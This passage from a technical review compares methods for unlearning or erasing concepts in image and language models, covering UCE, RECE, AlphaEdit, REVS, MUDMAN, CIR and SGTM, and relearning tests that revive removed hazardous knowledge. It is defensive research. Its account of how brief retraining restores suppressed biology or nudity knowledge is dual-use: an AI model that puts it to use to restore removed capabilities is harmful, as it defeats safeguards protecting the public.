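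Repetition can also help a one-shot edit. RECE repeats UCE's edit on embeddings that still produce the concept. The NudeNet detector found 646 nude body parts in the unedited model's I2P pictures, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The extra rounds took 2.2 seconds and removed almost two-thirds of the detections that remained after UCE. They also moved the pictures further from the original model's, raising the FID between the two sets from 1.82 to 2.82.

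This is close to a controlled test of repetition, since both methods use the same formula on the same matrices. But RECE repeats its search for inputs, while TRuST repeats its search for weights. RECE's search also provides a natural stopping point, which TRuST's mask does not. After three rounds, the embeddings RECE found no longer produced nudity, and erasing more of them would have damaged ordinary pictures.

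The two kinds of repetition can be compared roughly. Sculpting Memory left about 6% of the detected body parts and RECE left about 10%, though the counts come from different papers and may depend on how each team set the detector. Still, RECE removed nearly as large a share in a few seconds.

### Knowledge editing in language models

Researchers usually use knowledge editing to correct facts in a language model, for example by changing its answer about who holds an office. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it for unlearning by making the new answer a refusal, such as "I don't know". They compared five editing methods with four fine-tuning methods.

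Some editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, treat certain feed-forward layers as a store of facts and calculate a change to their weights. AlphaEdit also restricts the change to directions that should leave other knowledge unchanged. WISE keeps its edits in a separate memory.

One test used 40 facts that Llama2-7B had learned in its original training, and another used 20 questions about invented contracts that the team had taught it by fine-tuning. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, so a good method scores low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82 on the facts and 1.0 on the contracts.

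| Method | Facts, forget set | Facts, retain set | Contracts, forget set | Contracts, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. DPO here trains the model to prefer refusals.

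On facts from the original training, AlphaEdit made the model forget more of what it should forget than either fine-tuning method did, and the model also retained more of the rest. The opposite happened with the contracts, where AlphaEdit destroyed most of what the model should have kept. Li and colleagues suggest that models may store knowledge from the two kinds of training differently, and that editing methods suit knowledge from the original training because researchers designed them for it.

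AlphaEdit's edits also remained fairly effective when GPT-4 reworded the questions about facts. Its forget score rose from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with increases from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference and from 0.36 to 0.52 for DPO.

As ROME's one-shot edits accumulated, the model forgot nearly everything along with the target facts, which led to the near-zero scores. Li and colleagues reduced this damage by merging several questions into a single edit with one shared refusal. Merging five questions at a time reduced 80 facts to 16 edits. ROME then scored 1.622 on a combined measure where 2 is perfect and 1 means the model is useless or has forgotten nothing. AlphaEdit scored 1.636 and gradient difference 1.596.

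These results suggest that fine-tuning isn't always worth the extra time, and that a re-selecting method for language models should have to beat AlphaEdit as well as older fine-tuning methods. They aren't direct evidence about re-selection, because none of the nine methods recomputes a mask during training. The fine-tuning methods are also basic and use no mask, so a method with a good mask might still beat AlphaEdit even if AlphaEdit beats them.

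Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, come closer to re-selection. Their method removes private data such as email addresses by editing neurons one after another. In each layer it:

1. Takes the neurons that respond most strongly to the prompt, and picks the one that most promotes the unwanted token.
2. Edits that neuron so that it promotes the token less.
3. Runs the edited model to see how far down its list of likely tokens the unwanted one now comes.
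4. Repeats this until the token is far enough down or the number of edits reaches a limit.

REVS searches again after each edit, but the search within a layer can't discover a backup neuron, because editing one neuron's output doesn't change how strongly the others in that layer respond or which tokens they promote. The method therefore edits a layer's neurons in an order that was set before the first edit in that layer, much like UnAct in ResNet-18. The edits can affect which neurons it chooses in later layers. Within a layer, though, repeating the search mainly determines how many neurons to edit, which a fixed-length list can't do.

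REVS worked better than its competitors on email addresses that the language model GPT-J had memorised. It scored 97.2 out of 100 for pushing target tokens out of the model's likely answers, compared with 88.2 for a modified version of MEMIT and 55.6 for constrained fine-tuning. It also preserved 69% of the other memorised addresses, compared with 58% for MEMIT and 2% for fine-tuning. But on invented social security numbers, MEMIT preserved 84% of the numbers that should have stayed and REVS only 70%. Ashuach and colleagues found that their way of choosing neurons worked better than choosing them at random or by gradient, so the choice of neurons seems to matter for this kind of edit.

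### Choosing an approach

A one-shot edit is sensible to try first because it takes seconds, and a developer who keeps a copy of the old weights can undo it just as quickly. Testing the edited model will take far longer than making the edit. If UCE or RECE removes enough of the concept for the intended use, there is little reason to spend 15 minutes or more on TRuST.

One-shot edits are also the practical choice for long lists of concepts. A hundred separate requests would take two minutes with UCE, 25 hours with CSR and 72 hours with CIP. UCE can handle all hundred in a single calculation, and its image quality remained good with up to about a hundred artists removed. Mansi and colleagues tested TRuST on at most ten concepts, so its behaviour on a hundred is unknown. For language models, it seems wise to merge requests before editing, and to choose a method such as ALKN if requests will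 keep arriving for months.

A fixed mask makes sense when a developer needs to know in advance which weights will change. For example, a company that has already tested a model thoroughly might want to limit how much of it could behave differently afterwards. A small mask suits this purpose better than SalUn's default, which covers half the weights and so offers little protection. SalUn's results on nudity also suggest that it is a poor choice where image quality matters.

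Re-selection is most worth trying for one or a few concepts that people will work hard to bring back, such as nudity in a public image generator. An hour of computing time matters little in that case, and TRuST has the lowest attack success rates in its table, even if the comparison is tilted in its favor. CIP resists attacks better than CSR and needs much less memory. I2P prompts alone aren't an adequate test for either objective, because MACE and SalUn also do well on them.

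A developer who already fine-tunes with a mask can test re-selection most easily by rebuilding the mask every 50 or 100 steps. This adds little to the run time and needs no new loss function. If the results are no better than with a fixed mask, rebuilding the mask at every step is unlikely to be worth the extra hours.

A filter such as SAFREE avoids editing the model, but it slows the generation of every picture. In its developers' tests, a picture took 9.85 seconds with the filter and 6.78 seconds with a UCE-edited model. After about 300 pictures, the filter has added 15 minutes, which is as long as CSR takes to train, although the filter and CSR were timed on different graphics cards. For a busy service, even the slower kinds of edit soon take less total time than the filter.

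## Can the removed knowledge be recovered?

TRuST's low attack rates come from prompt-based tests. Mansi and colleagues assume an attacker who can study the edited weights but doesn't change them. Anyone who downloads an open model can also train it further, so it matters whether the concept is gone from the weights or only from the output.

If a model never produces a concept, the knowledge may have been removed or only suppressed. Suppose that some units add 5 points to the score of a forbidden answer. Unlearning could reduce that contribution to zero, or it could leave it unchanged and make other units subtract 6. The model doesn't give the answer in either case, but in the second, any later training that weakens the subtraction brings the answer back, even if the training data never contains it.

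### What a relearning test adds

In a relearning test, researchers train the edited model briefly and check whether the removed knowledge returns. The simplest version uses the removed material itself as training data. This can teach the material from scratch, since a model that had never seen a nude could learn to draw one from enough pictures. The result therefore means little unless researchers also know how fast such a model would learn.

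A stricter version of the test is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on the others. Suppose a developer removes 100 unrelated facts, and accuracy on four-option questions falls to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The developer then retrains the model on 80 of the facts, and accuracy on the other 20 rises to 60%. The retraining data didn't include those 20 answers, so many of them must still have been in the weights. If accuracy stays at 25%, either the facts are gone or the retraining was too short to recover them.

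### TRuST after further training

Mansi and colleagues used the simple version. They trained a model that had unlearned nudity on 349 real images of nudity, with machine-written captions, for 30 steps:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-image score | 0.276% | 0.375% |
| Attack success rate on I2P | 0.274% | 0.379% |
| CLIP score, harmless prompts | 0.310 | 0.315 |
| Change in FID | 0.095 | 0.030 |

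They describe the recovery as negligible, which is fair for this amount of training. But 30 steps is only half of what CSR needed to remove the concept and less than a third of what CIP needed. The training would cover less than a tenth of the 349 pictures at one picture per step, or each picture about once at twelve per step.

Brief retraining can still expose shallow unlearning, at least in language models. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou tested models on questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered 64.6% of them correctly. A model that had unlearned the material with DPO was back up to 54.5% after training on ten examples.

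TRuST's result would mean more if it were compared with the same 30-step attack on models edited with UCE or SalUn. If the attack brought nudity back in either of those models, TRuST's resistance would be impressive. If it failed on all of them, the attack was probably too weak to tell the methods apart. A longer attack would also show whether the small rise levels off or continues.

Mansi and colleagues also ran the edited models at lower numerical precision, because rounding can undo an edit that consists of small changes. If a format can store only multiples of 0.01, an edit that moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503 disappears. The attack rates hardly changed:

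| Objective | Precision | I2P | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP | 32-bit | 0.83% | 4.9% |
| CIP | 16-bit (fp16) | 0.84% | 3.9% |
| CIP | 16-bit (bf16) | 0.87% | 4.4% |
| CSR | 32-bit | 0.98% | 5.3% |
| CSR | 16-bit (fp16) | 0.97% | 4.9% |
| CSR | 16-bit (bf16) | 0.96% | 5.2% |

The differences look like chance. All six UnlearnDiffAtk rates match whole numbers of successes out of 1,180 pictures. If that is the sample size, the largest gap for CIP is 58 successes against 46, and counts of that size easily vary by about seven from run to run. Sixteen bits is also a mild reduction in precision, and an 8-bit or 4-bit version would be a harder test.

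CIP's rate is 4.9% at full precision, compared with 1.18% in the paper's main table. This gap is unexplained and much larger than any effect of precision. The relearning test starts from a third rate for I2P, 0.27%, possibly because it uses a different detector.

### Facts that survive unlearning in language models

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger introduced the stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied several unlearning methods to language models, retrained the models on some of the facts, and tested them on the rest. For facts the models had learned in pretraining, no method came close to halving the accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, even when the unlearning was strong enough to start damaging the model.

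They later corrected one of their four datasets, a set of names paired with random birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. The first version sometimes gave the same name two different birthdays. After the correction, retraining no longer brought the birthdays back, so unlearning seemed to have removed them. The results for the three sets of pretrained facts didn't change.

Facts that a model learns in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Or random birthdays may be too unrelated for retraining on some to revive the others, in which case the test would miss knowledge that was still there. But the exact years of historical events also seem largely unrelated, and retraining did revive those. One dataset isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

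The correction is still a reason for caution about TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors that was used for many of the SIMU and ALKN results. Models learn about these authors through fine-tuning, so success on TOFU may overstate how well a method would remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

Deeb and Roger also trained the birthdays into one set of layers and ran unlearning on different layers. Retraining recovered the facts. Editing the wrong layers can therefore suppress knowledge without removing it, which matters for any method that searches only part of the network, such as TRuST, which is limited to cross-attention.

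### Updating only where forgetting does no harm

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, set out to make unlearning hard to reverse. Their method chooses afresh at every step which weights the forgetting update may change. Each step has five stages:

1. Calculate the gradient of the retain loss, add it to a running average, and update the model with that average.
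2. Train a second copy of the model, the "adversary", on the forget set.
3. Calculate the forgetting gradient on the adversary, and scale it to a fixed overall length.
4. Set the forgetting gradient to zero for every weight where its sign differs from the sign of the running retain average.
5. Apply what remains to the main model.

Every so often, the method replaces the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model.

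Stage 4, disruption masking, lets the forgetting update move a weight only if the move should also lower the retain loss. The simple mask that badly damaged Dine and colleagues' classifier used the same sign test. Two differences may explain why the test works better here. MUDMAN's running average makes the retain signs less noisy, and MUDMAN masks only the forgetting update, so the retain update can still repair any weight the method trains.

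The signs agree for about half of the weights, so the mask is large. Disruption masking limits harm to the retained knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular weight in the trained layers stays the same, because the selection can change at every step and the retain update has no mask.

Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning switches knowledge off long before erasing it, after which gradients can no longer be used to locate it. MUDMAN therefore trains a copy of the model, called the adversary, on the forget set. This switches the knowledge back on, so the next gradient can be used to locate it. TRuST repeats its measurement on the edited model without first reactivating dormant knowledge, so it could miss units that MUDMAN would find.

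Sondej and colleagues also tried locating the unwanted knowledge only once. They added up the forgetting gradients over the original model and reused that total throughout training, while still updating the retain signs. This worked about as well as the full method at first, but later the stored gradient seemed to become outdated. They give no figures for this comparison, and they did most of this exploratory work on a model with only 14 million weights. The result is still useful evidence for repeating the search, because it suggests that the original search stops being good enough partway through training.

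MUDMAN's developers tested whether the removed knowledge could be recovered by retraining the edited models on the forget set. Across three models and two kinds of material, MUDMAN beat their version of TAR, an earlier method that also trains against an adversary. They reported a 40% improvement, most of it due to disruption masking. But they had removed TAR's first stage to make the comparison cleaner, so the full method might have done better.

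Retraining was again limited. The test on hazardous biology allowed 480 forward and backward passes for unlearning and 240 for relearning. A model that had unlearned nothing scored 43.5% after the same retraining, and guessing would give 25%. In the discussion of the team's progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, one reader wondered how much of the robustness was due to too little relearning. The reply called the fall in accuracy "underwhelming" and promised a test on held-out facts in the next paper.

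### Removing what facts have in common

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) attributes the recovery of unlearned facts to collateral damage. Unlearning can make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" either by removing the fact or by damaging the model's representation of the word "capital". In a small Llama model, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Later training on other capitals can repair the shared damage, which may also restore the answer "Paris".

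To test this explanation, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and noted when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. Forgetting before that point survived retraining, while later forgetting was usually reversible. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, choosing the highest value at which this pattern held, so it may not carry over to other models. But the pattern could explain Deeb and Roger's results, since they allowed the retain loss to rise by 5%.

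Sondej and Yang also think that masking single weights is too fine-grained. The gradient for a weight is the activation coming into it multiplied by the gradient coming back from the output side. Take two incoming activations of 2 and 1, and two returning gradients of 3 and 0.5:

| | Activation 2 | Activation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returning gradient 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Returning gradient 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

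If the first activation represents something general, such as "capital", both updates in its column are likely to do damage. Masking weights individually may block the update of 6 but allow the update of 1. In the example about capitals, masking individual weights left the damage to another capital at 33% of the useful effect, which was measured on a rewording of the target fact. Masking whole rows and columns reduced the damage to 5%.

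One activation can take part in representing several things, so CIR removes directions instead of single activations. It treats directions that are common across the training texts as irrelevant to any one fact. If an activation is (3, 4) and the common direction is (1, 0), CIR replaces it with (0, 4) before calculating the update. In full:

cleaned activation = activation − its part along the mean − its parts along the first 24 principal components

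The principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most. CIR cleans the backpropagated gradients in the same way, using 36 components, and multiplies the cleaned activations and gradients to get the weight update.

CIR recomputes the common directions after each full pass through the forget set. The first pass collects activations and gradients without changing the weights. In every later pass, CIR uses the directions from the previous pass to clean each batch. It never ranks weights or builds a mask, so it can change any weight in the feed-forward layers it trains. Sondej and Yang recompute the directions because these drift during training, but they don't test a version that keeps the first set, so their results don't show how much recomputing helps.

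CIR was tested on Llama-3.1-8B with the stricter relearning test, which retrains the model on 80% of the hazardous facts and tests it on the rest. After retraining, the drop in accuracy from CIR was 80 times as large as the drop from the best competing method for biology, and 30 times as large for cybersecurity.

Those ratios make the difference sound more precise than it is. The competing methods barely reduced accuracy, so small changes in their results would change the ratios greatly. For example, a reduction of 40 points is 80 times a reduction of 0.5 points but only 40 times a reduction of 1 point. The held-out facts also numbered only a few dozen per subject. The paper's claim of 30 times less disruption has a different problem, because it compares the thresholds at which Sondej and Yang stopped each method. They stopped CIR when the loss on general text had risen by 0.1%, but let it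 rise by 3% for the other methods because none of them had reduced accuracy by more than one point at 0.1%.

Even so, CIR did much better under the stricter limit, on the kind of test that earlier methods failed. It was also fast, taking about four minutes for 112 biology facts. The main uncertainty is scale, since Sondej and Yang expect real safety work to involve orders of magnitude more facts. They also doubt that the method would work unchanged on tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may depend on the same common directions that CIR leaves alone.

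### Deciding in advance where knowledge will go

MUDMAN and CIR both have to find knowledge in models whose ordinary training did not control where it was stored. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) avoid this search in *Beyond Data Filtering* by choosing the location before training starts. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), works like the special training of the models that Wybitul and colleagues studied. Only a few reserved units learn from texts on the unwanted subject, and those units are off for texts that are clearly about something else. If a text's label is uncertain, training on it proceeds normally.

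After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The same kind of deletion failed to remove dogs from Stable Diffusion, but SGTM's training prepares the model for it. Unlike re-selection, SGTM never changes the mask.

Shilov and colleagues trained a language model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. They reserved the same number of units in each layer as in Wybitul and colleagues' models, then measured how much retraining each edited model needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained normally:

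| Method | Relearning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak data filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict data filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU is a fine-tuning method that disrupts a trained model's internal response to the unwanted material. Weak filtering leaves biology articles out of the training data, and strict filtering also leaves out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

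SGTM took seven times as many steps to reverse as RMU. The comparison with filtering is more informative, because this test trains on biology itself, which any model would eventually learn. SGTM's model relearned biology no faster than the filtered model, which had seen hardly any, and that is about the best result an unlearning method can achieve. But part of its resistance may come from being a slightly weaker model, since it also did a little worse on general text. A normally trained model could match its performance there with about 5% less compute.

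SGTM also works well despite labelling mistakes. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small bilingual model but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as a normal model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved units start to specialise in Spanish, they also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish text.

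The largest model they tested is tiny by current standards, and too weak for a meaningful score on hazardous-knowledge questions. The method also requires control of pretraining and a list of unwanted subjects before pretraining begins. It might suit a company planning its next model, which could keep the full version for trusted users and release a version without the reserved units. It can't remove nudity from an existing model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, or handle a deletion request that arrives after training.
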